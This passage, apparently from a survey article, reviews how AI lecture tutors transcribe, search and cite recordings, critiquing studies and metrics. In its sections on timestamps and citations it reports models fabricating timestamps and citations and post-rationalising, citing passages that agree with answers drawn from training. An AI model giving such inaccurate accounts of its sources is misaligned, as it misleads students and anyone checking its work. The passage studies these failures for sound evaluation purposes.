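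Finally, software can group sentences by subject. In *Intra-Video Temporal-Aware RAG*, Shafiq, Ejaz and colleagues (2026) compare the embeddings of neighbouring sentences and merge them if their cosine similarity is above a threshold and the pause between them is short. Setting the threshold too low made the segments too long, while setting it too high broke the text into fragments. In the 12:40 passage, "For this course we start at 0.01" has almost no words in common with the sentence before it, so a high threshold might separate them. A link to the second sentence would then be precise, but nothing in that segment would indicate that 0.01 is a learning rate.

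### What the lecturer wrote or pointed at

Formulas lose information when read aloud. In *Intelligibility of Text-to-Speech Systems for Mathematical Expressions* (2025), listeners wrote down formulas read by a computer. Some confused pi, phi and five. Some also wrote a² − b²/a for (a² − b²)/a. If a is 4 and b is 2, the first equals 15 and the second equals 3. A speech recogniser has the same difficulty because different formulas can be spoken with the same words. If a lecturer writes a formula in silence, there is nothing to transcribe.

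Pointing causes similar trouble. "This term goes to zero here" is clear to people in the lecture hall but nearly useless in a transcript. Furst and Venkateshwaran suggest that lecturers may name things more explicitly once they know that software will process their words. For existing recordings, the missing information has to come from the images. In *AD4EDU*, a study of spoken lecture descriptions for blind and low-vision people, Psychias and Gao (2026) give a model several still images from around each important moment, the slide text, and the transcript from five seconds before to at most eight seconds after. The model can then try to name what the lecturer pointed at.

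To match slides to a lecturer's words, Koneru, Retkowski and colleagues (2025), in *BOOM*, take a screenshot from the middle of each stretch of speech. If the lecturer changes slides during that stretch, some of the words will have the wrong picture. Software that reads text from images also makes errors. On photographs of signs and similar scenes, the program Koneru and colleagues chose had a character error rate of 13.5%, while another common program had 56.4%. Slides are usually easier to read than street signs, so the error rates may be lower for lectures.

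There is good evidence that slides improve transcription, but the evidence that they improve answers is more mixed. Sinhamahapatra and Niehues trained a speech recogniser to use slide images and reduced its word errors by about a third, both overall and for specialised terms. Koneru and colleagues had language models answer questions from transcripts made with and without slides. Using slides for transcription improved the scores in eight of the twelve combinations of language and model, mostly by a little, and lowered them in the other four. The models saw only the transcripts, not the slides, which may explain the small gains.

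Shafiq and colleagues instead add written descriptions of the slides to the transcript. Without these descriptions, their system's score for word overlap with the reference answers fell from 23.5% to 16.4%. But their software gives priority to speech. When a description overlaps too much in time with speech, the software drops it or merges it into the transcript, so a formula could disappear just as the lecturer is talking about it.

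### Times that stop matching the video

Even a perfect transcript is hard to check if its timestamps are wrong. Barański and colleagues joined the stretches of speech into one file before transcribing it, which was fine for their experiment. A tutor that did the same would have to convert the timestamps back to match the original video. If the detector had removed 90 seconds of silence before the 12:40 passage, the transcript would place it at 11:10. The error would grow with each pause removed, so links might work near the start of the lecture but be minutes off near the end.

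Language models can also invent timestamps. Stan's tools for instructors used a small model to list the questions in each lecture, and for 26 of the 35 lectures it returned exactly eight questions, with fabricated timestamps. Keeping references out of model-written text is safer. CourseBlueprint at first put slide references in the instructions for its slide designer, which rewrote them and lost all nine on one topic. When software stored the references separately and inserted the images itself, it preserved nine of ten slides on that topic.

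A new version of a recording can also make old links and transcripts wrong. If the lecturer trims two minutes of chatter from the start of the video, the passage moves from 12:40 to 10:40, and the old link opens what used to be at 14:40. If the lecturer re-records the lecture and changes the starting rate to 0.001, the old transcript will still contain 0.01. Builders therefore need to store which version of the recording each segment came from and process the lecture again when the recording changes.

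### When the transcript is wrong

Stan's student tool bases its answers on the textbook's index and cites chapters and pages, so a transcription error such as "GASB" doesn't give students a wrong citation. A tutor that answers from the lectures themselves lacks this protection. If the speech recogniser transcribes 0.01 as 0.1, the tutor may reply that the course starts at 0.1 and link to 12:40. This answer matches the transcript but misreports the lecturer, so a check against the transcript will pass it and would flag the correct answer, 0.01, as unsupported. Someone has to open the link and listen, or look at the slide if the number is on it, to find the mistake.

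## Finding the moment that answers the question

An accurate transcript is useful only if the tutor can find the right part of it. The student who asks which learning rate the invented course uses needs the segment at 12:40, but a full set of lectures can contain thousands of segments. If the search picks the wrong segments, the answer may be unsupported, and its link will open the wrong part of the recording.

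### Searching by words and by meaning

Keyword search ranks segments by the words they share with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones, adds less for each further repetition of a word, and corrects for length so that long segments don't rank higher simply because they contain more words. Keyword search works well when students use the lecturer's terms, but fails when they use other words or when the speech recogniser has transcribed the lecturer's words incorrectly.

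Embedding search compares the question with each segment by cosine similarity, so it can match a paraphrase, even in another language. *LECTURE4ALL* (Wrobel, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the University of Hamburg's lecture recordings in which a question in English can find a passage in a German lecture. Embeddings are less reliable for telling apart sentences that differ only in a small but important detail, such as "we start at 0.01" and "we start at 0.1".

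Whether keyword or embedding search does better depends on the course. In a test by Kovalev and Kumar, embedding search put a correct segment first for 35% of questions, against 25% for keyword search. But for one of the models Tang and colleagues tried on their C programming lectures, they gave keywords 85% of the weight in a combined search, and using embeddings alone made the results markedly worse. This may be because questions about C often contain exact terms such as "malloc", the function that reserves memory.

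Many systems, including CourseChat, run both searches and merge the results. *What's the Best Way to Retrieve Slides?* (Giouroukis, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of merging. One takes half of its results from each list. The other, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each item by adding up 1/(c + rank) across the lists, where c is a constant, often 60. With c at 60, a segment that comes third in both lists gets 1/63 + 1/63, or about 0.032. A segment that comes first in one list and fortieth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026, so the segment that both searches rank fairly highly comes out ahead.

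### Reranking and near-duplicates

Embedding search is fast because the software calculates the segments' embeddings in advance, but it therefore has to summarise each segment without knowing what anyone will ask. A reranker is a second model that reads the question and a segment together and scores how well they match. This is usually more accurate but much slower, so developers use it only on a shortlist. Giouroukis and colleagues retrieved 100 candidates and kept the best ten after reranking. Kovalev and Kumar reranked 50 candidates in 0.14 seconds, while writing the answer took 1.27 seconds.

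A reranker can't recover a segment that the first search left off the shortlist, and it adds little if that search was already good. In Kovalev and Kumar's best system, reranking raised the share of questions with a correct segment in first place only from 52% to 54%.

Overlapping segments cause a different problem. The top results for a question may all come from the same half-minute of lecture. To avoid this, Kovalev and Kumar used maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which picks segments one at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every remaining candidate and takes the highest:

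score = α × relevance to the question − (1 − α) × similarity to the closest segment already chosen

They set α to 0.6. Suppose the system has already chosen the window at 12:40. The next window has a relevance of 0.85 but a similarity of 0.9 to the first, so it scores 0.6 × 0.85 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.15. A remark in a later lecture has a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.4, so it scores 0.26 and the system chooses it instead. This choice could matter a great deal if the remark is "from now on we'll start at 0.001".

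### How to score a search

Recall at k is the share of questions for which a correct segment appears among the first k results. If a tutor gives its model ten segments, recall at 10 measures how often the model receives a correct segment. If the tutor shows the student a single link, recall at 1 is more useful.

Another common measure, nDCG at 10, also accounts for the order of the top ten segments. When only one segment is correct, the score is 1 if it comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.5 if it comes third, and 0 if it isn't in the top ten.

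These measures need a rule for counting a segment as correct, since a segment rarely starts and stops exactly where the explanation does. Temporal overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), divides the time two stretches share by the total time they cover together. Suppose the explanation runs from 100 to 130 seconds. A segment from 110 to 130 shares 20 seconds with it, and the two cover 30 seconds in total, so the IoU is 20/30, or 0.67. A segment from 120 to 140 shares only 10 seconds, and the two cover 40 in total, so the IoU is 0.25.

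IoU penalises extra and missing material alike, but students would probably mind missing material more. If the explanation runs from 100 to 130 seconds, a segment from 85 to 130 scores 0.67 (30/45), and so does one from 110 to 130 (20/30). The first makes the student wait 15 seconds but plays the whole explanation, while the second skips the first ten seconds, where the lecturer may have defined the terms.

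### CourseTimeQA

Kovalev and Kumar's test set, CourseTimeQA, contains 52.3 hours of openly licensed lectures from six courses and 902 questions. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and human annotators checked and edited them. Each question comes with a short reference answer and the start and end times of the passage that answers it. The researchers tested their search models on each course in turn after training them on the other five, so the results measure how well the models work on a new course. Every search covered all 18,828 windows from the six courses, which is harder than searching a single course.

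Their own method combines the transcript of each window with four still images from it.

| Search method | Recall at 1 | Recall at 10 | nDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, transcript only | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Embeddings, transcript only | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Keywords and embeddings with a reranker, transcript only | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Transcript and images | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
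| Transcript and images with a reranker | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Transcript and images with a reranker and MMR | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Adding images helped much more than reranking or removing near-duplicates. A search that used only the four images put a correct window first for 48% of questions. That is better than either of the simple transcript searches, so the slides and board evidently contain much of what people ask about. Adding images helped more in courses with many diagrams than in courses that were mostly discussion.

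Better search also led to fewer unsupported claims. Kovalev and Kumar had one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write answers from the results of different searches, and two people rated the claims in a sample of 200 items. With a transcript-only search, the retrieved evidence contradicted or did not support 14% of the claims. The full system lowered this to 8% and raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 41% to 50%. Replacing Mistral with GPT-4.1 in the full system lowered the 8% only to 6%. Both models are now old, but at the time improving the search made more difference than using a stronger model.

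The raters compared the claims with the retrieved segments, not with the whole lecture, so they would count a claim as supported if it came accurately from the wrong segment. For example, if a search for the starting learning rate returned a passage about a different network that starts at 0.1, the answer "0.1" would count as supported. They would also count a claim as unsupported if the lecturer made it in a segment the search missed.

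Transcription errors made the search worse. Kovalev and Kumar split the questions into four equal groups by transcript word error rate. From the cleanest group to the noisiest, nDCG fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for their system and from 0.78 to 0.68 for the transcript-only search with a reranker. The images helped by about the same amount in every group, so they did little extra to make up for bad transcripts. The noisier lectures may also have been harder to search for other reasons, such as their subject.

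Timing results were the weakest. The top-ranked window reached an IoU of 0.5 for only 39% of questions, and at least one of the top five windows did for 61%. With a looser threshold of 0.3, the figures were 55% and 79%.

Part of the shortfall comes from the length of the windows. For a 60-second explanation, a 20-second window can have an IoU of at most 20/60, or 0.33, however good the search is. No 20-second window can reach 0.5 if the explanation lasts more than 40 seconds or less than 10. The passage at 12:40 lasts ten seconds, so a window that contains all of it only just reaches the threshold. The 39% figure therefore probably understates how often a link would take students to the right explanation. But even by the looser standard, the first result was wrong for almost half the questions, so a tutor that shows only one link will often send students to the wrong place.

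### A time filter that needs the answer

Shafiq and colleagues argue that similarity isn't enough for lectures, because a passage can be about the right topic but come from the wrong moment, so their system adds a time filter. They tested it on LectQA-Vid, a set of 100 short computer science videos from YouTube with 30 questions each, half of them multiple-choice. For every question, annotators marked the stretch of video that contains the answer.

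The filter seemed to make a large difference. Without it, the score for word overlap with the reference answers fell from 23.5% to 11.4%. Removing any other part of the system reduced performance less. Shafiq and colleagues conclude that lecture search needs to account for time.

But the filter appears to use information that an AI tutor wouldn't have in real use. It keeps only segments within a time interval attached to the question, with a small tolerance on either side. Shafiq and colleagues say the tolerance allows for slight mismatches between retrieved segments and "annotated timestamps", which suggests that annotators marked the interval as containing the answer. A real student's question doesn't come with such an interval, and if it did, the tutor could open the video there without searching. If this reading is right, the experiment shows only that search works better when it is limited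 to roughly the right part of the video.

In one of the published failures, the question was when the narrator talks about off-page SEO, which means improving a website's search ranking through things like links from other sites. The system retrieved an earlier part of the video, which was about on-page SEO. A filter set to the correct interval should have excluded that part, unless the tolerance was wide for a video of only two to five minutes. The filter also limits the search to the right video, which a tutor built into a video player could legitimately do. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of knowing the video from the effect of knowing the interval.

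Shafiq and colleagues also tested a simpler system that searched the transcripts and image descriptions without a time filter, and its answers scored 61.00% for similarity to the reference answers. Their full system without the filter searched the same material and also reranked the results, so it should have done about as well, but it scored 36.67%. Something other than the missing filter probably accounts for part of that drop.

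The number of test questions is unclear too. The stated split reserves 10% of the videos for testing, or ten videos and 300 questions, but the results cover 1,000 questions. The paper describes these in one place as a sample from the test videos and in another as a sample from all 3,000 questions. If the second description is right, most of the questions came from videos meant for training. This may not have affected the scores much, because the main models were already trained. But the sample would also include questions from the videos the researchers used to choose the filter's settings.

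Even with the filter, the system correctly answered only 50–57% of the four-option multiple-choice questions, depending on their difficulty. Using time may still be a sound idea, but this experiment can't show how much it would help a tutor.

A live tutor does know where the student paused the video. Islam, Manik and Wang (2025), in *ALIVE*, use this in an interactive version of a medical imaging course. Their system first shortlists segments by similarity and then adjusts the scores:

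adjusted score = similarity − λ × minutes between the middle of the segment and the pause

The constant λ sets how much a passage's distance in time lowers its score. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a student pauses at 13:15 to ask "why does it go up?" The passage at 12:40 has a similarity of 0.60 and its midpoint is half a minute away, so its adjusted score is 0.595. Another passage has a similarity of 0.70 but is 30 minutes away, so its score drops to 0.40. The nearby passage ranks higher, and it is probably the one the student wants.

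The same adjustment could give worse results when a student pauses near the end of the lecture to ask about something from the beginning. It also can't add a nearby segment that isn't already on the shortlist. Islam and colleagues report that without the adjustment, the results for short or ambiguous questions fitted the lecture context less well. They judged this by inspecting examples and give no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

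### Follow-up questions

Students often ask follow-up questions that make sense only in context. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (Gray and Hobbs, 2026) describes Beacon, a tutor for university programming modules, and notes that "Can you explain more?" is nearly useless as a search because it doesn't name a topic. Beacon therefore uses the conversation to rewrite each follow-up as a complete question, such as "Why can too large a learning rate raise the loss?" It searches with the rewritten question but also gives the model the student's original message, so that the reply fits the conversation.

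Shapiro and Lindemann measured the effect of a similar step in CourseChat. They changed how the software works out the subject of a follow-up from the recent conversation, but kept the same language model for writing answers. They tested both versions on six courses, using 20 conversations and 60 follow-ups per course. The search kept the intended topic in 23–52% of follow-ups before the change, depending on the course, and in 90–100% afterwards. Across all courses, the total rose from 127 to 346 of 360.

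The earlier and later figures aren't fully comparable, because for five of the courses the earlier ones come from running only the step that identifies the topic, while the later ones come from the complete system. Shapiro and Lindemann also warn that repeatedly developing a system on the same conversations can improve its results on them without helping with new ones. Still, the gain is too large to dismiss, and it didn't require a bigger model.

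A search that keeps the topic can still fail to find a passage about it. In the later test on five of the courses, 93 of the 400 messages returned no match. Twelve of these were intended, because the student had asked about a module outside the permitted scope. Another 15 were follow-ups to quiz questions, and the remaining 66 covered 24 topics. When the researchers searched for those topics in plainer terms, they found material on 19, so the wording of the question was usually the problem. For the other five, they would have to check whether the course lacked the material or the index was at fault.

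CourseChat returned no match in these cases because it discards passages below a minimum relevance score. Beacon has no minimum and always gives its model the seven highest-scoring passages. A minimum may lead a tutor to tell a student that the course doesn't cover something it does, but without one the model may receive seven irrelevant passages and invent an answer, as many models did in Roig's tests. Rewriting the question helps with both problems because it makes the right passage more likely to score well.

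### Returning the lecture without an answer

Some tools avoid unsupported claims more simply, by playing students part of the lecture instead of writing an answer. The student hears the lecturer's own words, so the tool can't misquote them or add anything from a model's training, but it can still choose the wrong part.

LECTURE4ALL searches the transcripts of recorded lectures and opens the video at the matching moment. The existing Hamburg platform searches only the recordings' titles and descriptions. Wrobel and colleagues gave 43 students a question to answer with one of the two systems. About 60% of those using LECTURE4ALL succeeded, usually within one or two searches, compared with 40% of those using the old platform, who often needed four or more. With so few participants, the difference in success could be due to chance, and a search limited to titles and descriptions is a weak baseline.

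The students' usability ratings differed more clearly. On a scale from 0 to 100, the old platform scored 49.4, LECTURE4ALL with an ordinary list of results scored 67.9, and a version that played short clips of the best matches scored 81.2. The two versions of LECTURE4ALL differed in how they presented the results, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that the search found the right moments. Wrobel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this directly.

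To compare their tool's choices with a lecturer's, Tang and colleagues gave five questions about C programming to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and asked the course lecturer to choose segments for the same questions. For two of the questions, the lecturer found no full answer, so only three could be compared. On those three, the average IoU with the lecturer's choices was 0.31 for GPT, 0.21 for Gemini and 0.05 for Qwen.

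Tang and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that GPT and Gemini chose more material than the lecturer did. They base this on two further measures, the share of a model's selection that the lecturer also chose and the share of the lecturer's selection that the model found. However, the printed formula for each measure matches the description of the other. If the calculations followed the formulas, GPT and Gemini chose less than the lecturer. The IoU figures are the same either way.

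A lecturer may explain pointers several times, so choices with low overlap can still be good. Three language models therefore read the transcripts of the selected segments and scored them from 1 to 5. The study counted a score only if all three models' scores were within a point of each other. On whether the segments were sufficient to answer the question, Gemini's segments averaged 4.20, GPT's 4.07, the lecturer's 4.00 and Qwen's 1.92.

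Tang and colleagues describe this as near-parity with the expert, but the evidence is weak. The lecturer's average covers only two questions, because the judges disagreed about the third, while the averages for Gemini and GPT cover all five. Gemini was also one of the judges, so it scored its own selections. And because the judges saw only transcripts, they couldn't tell whether a segment depended on code on the screen.

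GPT and Gemini returned segments for both questions that the lecturer left unanswered, although the models were instructed to return nothing if a question was irrelevant to all the transcripts. One question asked how to insert a node at the start of a linked list. The judges gave both models' segments 4.33 for sufficiency, so the lecturer may have overlooked something useful or applied a stricter standard. The other asked how to find and fix a memory leak. The models returned explanations of how C reserves and frees memory, which the judges considered relevant (4.33) but insufficient (2.33). Every word in those segments came from the lecturer, but a student could reasonably assume they contained the answer and waste time looking for it.

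Tang and colleagues also made the tool, running on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, available to a C course with 903 students. Students sent it 343 prompts over seven weeks, and 58% of its users came back. The segments it returned had a median length of 91 seconds. Students approved of the results 19 times and disapproved twice, but those 21 ratings cover at most 6% of the prompts, and students who found nothing useful may have left without rating it.

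The researchers describe engagement as strong, but 343 prompts is fewer than one for every two students. The Dublin tutor, which writes answers, received about 44 questions per student in the same length of time. The courses and tools differed in too many ways to say how much of the gap is due to the lack of written answers.

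## Linking each claim to a place in the lecture

A tutor that writes its own answers can still take students back to the lecturer's words. It can attach an evidence link to each claim, which opens the recording at the segment that supposedly supports it. In the invented course, the answer "the course starts at 0.01" might have a link labelled 12:40. To judge that link, someone has to ask four questions:

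- Does the link exist? A language model can write "72:40" for a lecture that lasts 50 minutes.
- Does it open the right place? The link may lead to 12:40 in a different lecture, or to a recording that the lecturer has since trimmed.
- Does the passage support the claim? If the tutor wrote 0.1, the link can open exactly the right ten seconds and the claim is still wrong.
- Did the model use the passage? It may have produced 0.01 from its training and added the link because the passage happened to agree.

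Software can easily check that a link exists. Checking whether the linked passage supports the claim means comparing the two, and even a careful reader can't tell from that comparison whether the model used the passage.

### Three ways to make a link

In the simplest method, the model cites passages as it writes. The software numbers the retrieved passages and puts them in the prompt, and the model adds a passage number after each sentence. The software then turns each number into a link to the start of that passage. If the software rejects numbers that aren't on its list, every link will lead to a real passage, but the model can still pick the wrong passage or misstate the right one.

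*Textbook-Embedded Virtual Teaching Assistant That Answers CS1 Questions With Verifiable Citations* (Han and Emara, 2026) describes a textbook assistant for a first programming course at the University of Toronto. The software stores a chapter and section with each piece of the textbook and sends the ten best matches to the model. The model returns an answer and the names of the sections it cites, which the software displays as links. A teaching assistant judged 93% of the answers accurate and the references correct in 89% of cases. If both figures count whole answers, at least 4% of the answers were accurate but had a wrong reference. The paper doesn't report how many answers the teaching assistant read. Each link goes to a whole section, so the student still has to find the relevant sentence.

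Other systems have the model copy relevant sentences from the retrieved passages before it writes an answer. The software searches for each quotation in its source and discards any it can't find, and the model writes its answer from the rest. If the software accepts only exact matches, every remaining quotation is in the transcript at a known location, but the answer may still distort its meaning.

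A system can also write the whole answer first, then split it into sentences or claims, search the lecture for each one and link the closest passage. Even the invented claim about Adam will get a link unless the system requires a minimum match score or checks that the passage supports the claim. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes a variant that uses extra computation to trace sources through signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns.

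| Method | Does the link exist? | Does it open the right place? | Does the passage support the claim? | Did the model use the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | Yes, if the software accepts only passages it supplied | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Possibly |
| Quoting first | Yes | It opens at the quoted words, if the match is exact | Not guaranteed | Probably, but not guaranteed |
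| Searching afterwards | Yes | It opens at the closest match, which may be wrong | Not guaranteed | The link can't show this |

### Citation recall and precision

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced two measures of citation quality as part of ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations. Both measures depend on whether a passage entails a statement, meaning that the statement must be true if the passage is.

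Citation recall is the share of sentences in an answer that have at least one citation and are entailed by their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that meet two conditions. The sentence must pass the recall test, and either the cited passage supports the sentence on its own or the other cited passages don't support it without this one.

Suppose the tutor links three of the four claims in the invented answer to 12:40 and leaves the other without a link:

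| Sentence | Link | Counts towards recall | Link counts towards precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too large a learning rate can raise the loss | 12:40 | Yes | Yes |
| The course starts at 0.1 | 12:40 | No | No |
| Too small a learning rate makes training slow | None | No | No link to count |
| The lecturer recommends the Adam optimiser | 12:40 | No | No |

Recall is 1/4 and precision is 1/3. If the tutor also linked the first sentence to the passage about the exam, precision would fall to 1/4, because the exam passage doesn't support the sentence and the 12:40 passage supports it on its own. Some sentences do need two passages. If a later lecture switches to 0.001, the sentence "the course starts at 0.01 and later uses 0.001" needs a link to each lecture, and both links count.

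ALCE scores each sentence as a whole, so a partly supported sentence can score the same as an unsupported one. "The course starts at 0.01 and uses the Adam optimiser", with a link to 12:40, gets zero for both recall and precision even though the link supports half of it. A tutor's developers would learn more by splitting such sentences into claims before scoring them. High citation scores also don't guarantee a good answer. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE measures correctness and fluency separately.

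In 2023, a version of ChatGPT that cited sources as it wrote had a citation recall of 73.6% on factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. Recall was 51.1% on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Those questions are closer to what students ask, but the model is long out of date.

Gao and colleagues used a second language model to judge entailment. It agreed with human judges on 85.1% of decisions about recall and 77.6% of those about precision. They also tried generating four answers to each question and keeping the one that this model scored highest for recall. This improved the answers, but the gain was smaller in human ratings than in the model's scores. On a sample rated both ways, recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9% in the model's scores and from 74.7% to 79.3% in the human ratings.

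### Does it matter when the citations are added?

Finding citations after the answer was written worked badly in ALCE. ChatGPT answered without seeing any passages, and software then linked each sentence to the closest of 100 search results. On the factual questions, the answers contained almost as many of the expected facts as when ChatGPT saw passages first (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. Gao and colleagues found that the model often wrote correct sentences that didn't resemble any of the passages. In a course, many such sentences would be correct but unsupported, and linking them to the nearest passage would make them seem to come from the lecturer.

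That test changed what the model had read as well as when the system added citations. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison that keeps the answers the same. Llama-3.1-70B first wrote answers with citations. The researchers then removed the citations and used a smaller model, with an add-on trained for citing, to insert new ones. Recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8%, while precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%. Answers from another model, Mixtral, showed the same pattern. With the new citations, a student would find support for fewer sentences but waste less time on useless links.

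Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found the reverse trade-off. On a set of fact-checking claims, citing while writing scored 94% for "correctness" and 27% for "coverage", while adding citations afterwards scored 75% and 74%. They recommend adding citations afterwards when mistakes have serious consequences. But the systems they compared also differed in how they searched and checked their evidence, so the timing of the citations may not explain the different scores.

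The scores are also hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and their definitions of recall and coverage are nearly identical. If recall were 27%, correctness couldn't exceed 43% even with perfect precision. The coverage figures therefore can't be measuring what the definition describes. The comparison with fixed answers is better evidence, although it involved only two answering models and one citing model.

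### Answers the model had already settled on

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from its training and then cites a passage that agrees. They argue that citations found by searching after the answer is written cannot reflect how the model reached it. Citations produced during writing can, but aren't guaranteed to.

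To look for post-rationalisation, they tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

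Wallat and colleagues report this as post-rationalisation in up to 57% of citations, but their test was designed to provoke it. A document that was already relevant may also be reasonable to cite once it contains the phrase. The 12% for random documents is more convincing, because a bare phrase at the end of an unrelated text does not support the claim.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models used the passages. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both an answer and the retrieved passages, changed it everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the new number must have used the passages, while one that repeats the old number probably relied on its training. The developers of the invented tutor could run this test by changing 0.01 to 0.03 in the 12:40 passage and checking which number the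 tutor gives.

Across six small open-weight models, 1.2–15.7% of the claims that Abbas and colleagues could classify came from training. In the four larger models, 89–100% of those claims still had a citation. An earlier version of the test gave rates roughly twice as high because the old date still appeared in some passage titles. For the largest model, the rate was 13.3% when dates were moved by 18–40 years and 8.5% when they were moved by two to five. Part of the measured rate therefore comes from cases where the model sensibly did not repeat an implausible date.

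More usefully, in about a quarter of the tests that model gave the altered date, mentioned the date it had learned in training and warned that the source might be wrong. A tutor that handled a lecturer's slip of the tongue this way would be faithful to the lecture and helpful.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment checks couldn't separate claims that came from training from those that came from the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from training picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, when such a passage exists. But in their experiment they removed the old number from every passage, so a good entailment check should have detected the contradiction. This failure shows that the checking models missed a changed number, which is a different weakness that better models can perhaps fix.

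Abbas and colleagues also checked which answers one of the models could give without passages. Of the claims it could already produce, 13.2% came from training even when passages were available, compared with 2.9% of the others. A model can't have learned a new course's exam date in training, so it has to take the date from the course material. The risk that it will rely on training instead is greater when the course covers a familiar topic but differs from the usual version, for example by using a starting value of 0.01 where most courses use 0.001.

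One reason for these citations may be that models produce answers and citations through partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to cite. This tendency depended heavily on whether the name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

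Van Dort and Heuss restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers, by amplifying the parts of the model involved in citing. They studied one small model and mostly questions involving one fact and one document, so larger models may work differently. If a tutor's model cites in the same way, the tutor could link the claim to any passage that mentions the learning rate, whether or not the passage supports it.

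A link to a supporting passage is useful to a student even if the model didn't use that passage, because the student mainly needs the passage to support the claim. Checking quotations before writing the answer is one attempt to make that more likely.

### Checking quotations before writing

*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for office staff at Bloomberg, the financial data company, rather than a tutor. The team built it after a month's trial of an ordinary RAG assistant with 55 employees and about 4,000 questions. That assistant sometimes invented web addresses or cited a real document that didn't contain the information. Even when it cited the right document, the relevant sentence could be hard to find.

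EvidenT answers a question in four steps:

1. It searches the company's wikis, manuals and other collections for relevant documents.
2. A language model copies out relevant passages word for word and gives the address of the document each one came from.
3. Software compares each passage with that document and keeps, trims, relinks or discards it.
4. The model writes an answer from the remaining passages, with a citation after every sentence.

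The comparison in step 3 uses runs of five consecutive words:

overlap = five-word runs in the passage that also occur in the document / all five-word runs in the passage

If the overlap is above 0.7, the software keeps the passage. If it is above zero but no higher than 0.7, the software keeps only the matching part. If there is no overlap, the model may have given the wrong address, so the software tries the other retrieved documents. If it finds one with an overlap above 0.7, it corrects the address. Otherwise, it discards the passage.

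A developer could use the same check on a transcript, with lecture segments in place of documents. Suppose the model copies "For this course we start at 0.01" but writes 0.1 instead of 0.01. Its sentence has seven words, which form three five-word runs, and two of those runs appear in the transcript. The overlap is 2/3, or 0.67, so the software trims the sentence to "For this course we start at", which removes the wrong number.

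The check works less well on longer quotations. If the model copies both sentences from 12:40 and makes the same mistake, the quotation has 19 words and 15 runs. Only the last run contains the number, so the overlap is 14/15, or 0.93, and the software keeps the wrong value. A tutor for a technical course could avoid this by also requiring every number to match exactly.

Lecturers repeating themselves could cause another problem. If the model links a quotation to the wrong lecture, and that lecture contains any five-word phrase from the quotation, the overlap won't be zero. The software will then trim the quotation instead of looking for the right lecture.

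Kabra and colleagues tested EvidenT on about 500 questions from the trial, using two versions of Llama. The smaller model gave the wrong address for 24% of the passages it extracted and the larger one for 13.5%, which left many addresses for the correction step to fix. With the larger model, five-word runs and a threshold of 0.7 reduced partly unsupported content from 10.7% to 0.6% and kept 91% of the passages. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced it to 0.2% but kept only 81%.

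They compared the full system with two prompts that simply asked the model to cite its sources:

| Method | Answers with an invalid citation: smaller model | Larger model | Answers citing an expert-approved source: smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for citations | 31% | 18% | 52% | 73% |
| Asking for a citation after every sentence | 54% | 23% | 47% | 71% |
| EvidenT | 0% | 0% | 77% | 93% |

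A citation is invalid if it points to a document that the search didn't return. EvidenT produced no invalid citations on 500 questions, although with that sample size the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Asking for more citations made the smaller model much worse, possibly because each extra citation is another chance to invent an address.

These results are a clear improvement, but neither measure tests every claim. An answer passes the first if all its citations lead to retrieved documents, whatever those documents contain. It passes the second if at least one citation leads to a document that an expert listed as sufficient to answer the question. An answer with five claims could therefore pass both with four of them unsupported. The second measure can also be too strict, because the experts didn't list every suitable document. Kabra and colleagues also report high similarity between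 answers and their sources, but similar wording doesn't show that a source supports a claim.

The method suits an office assistant better than a tutor. EvidenT's answers stay very close to the original wording, and Kabra and colleagues say it isn't meant for answers that paraphrase heavily or combine ideas. A tutor often has to do both, especially when a student hasn't understood the lecturer's explanation. The earlier check guarantees less as the final step rewrites a quotation more heavily.

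Smaller models may also be poor at copying text exactly. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) asked a very small model to quote evidence from accident reports. Under two of their prompts, only 54% and 59% of the quotations appeared word for word in the reports. The researchers also point out that an exact quotation may not support the conclusion attached to it.

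### Exact quotations and a wrong answer

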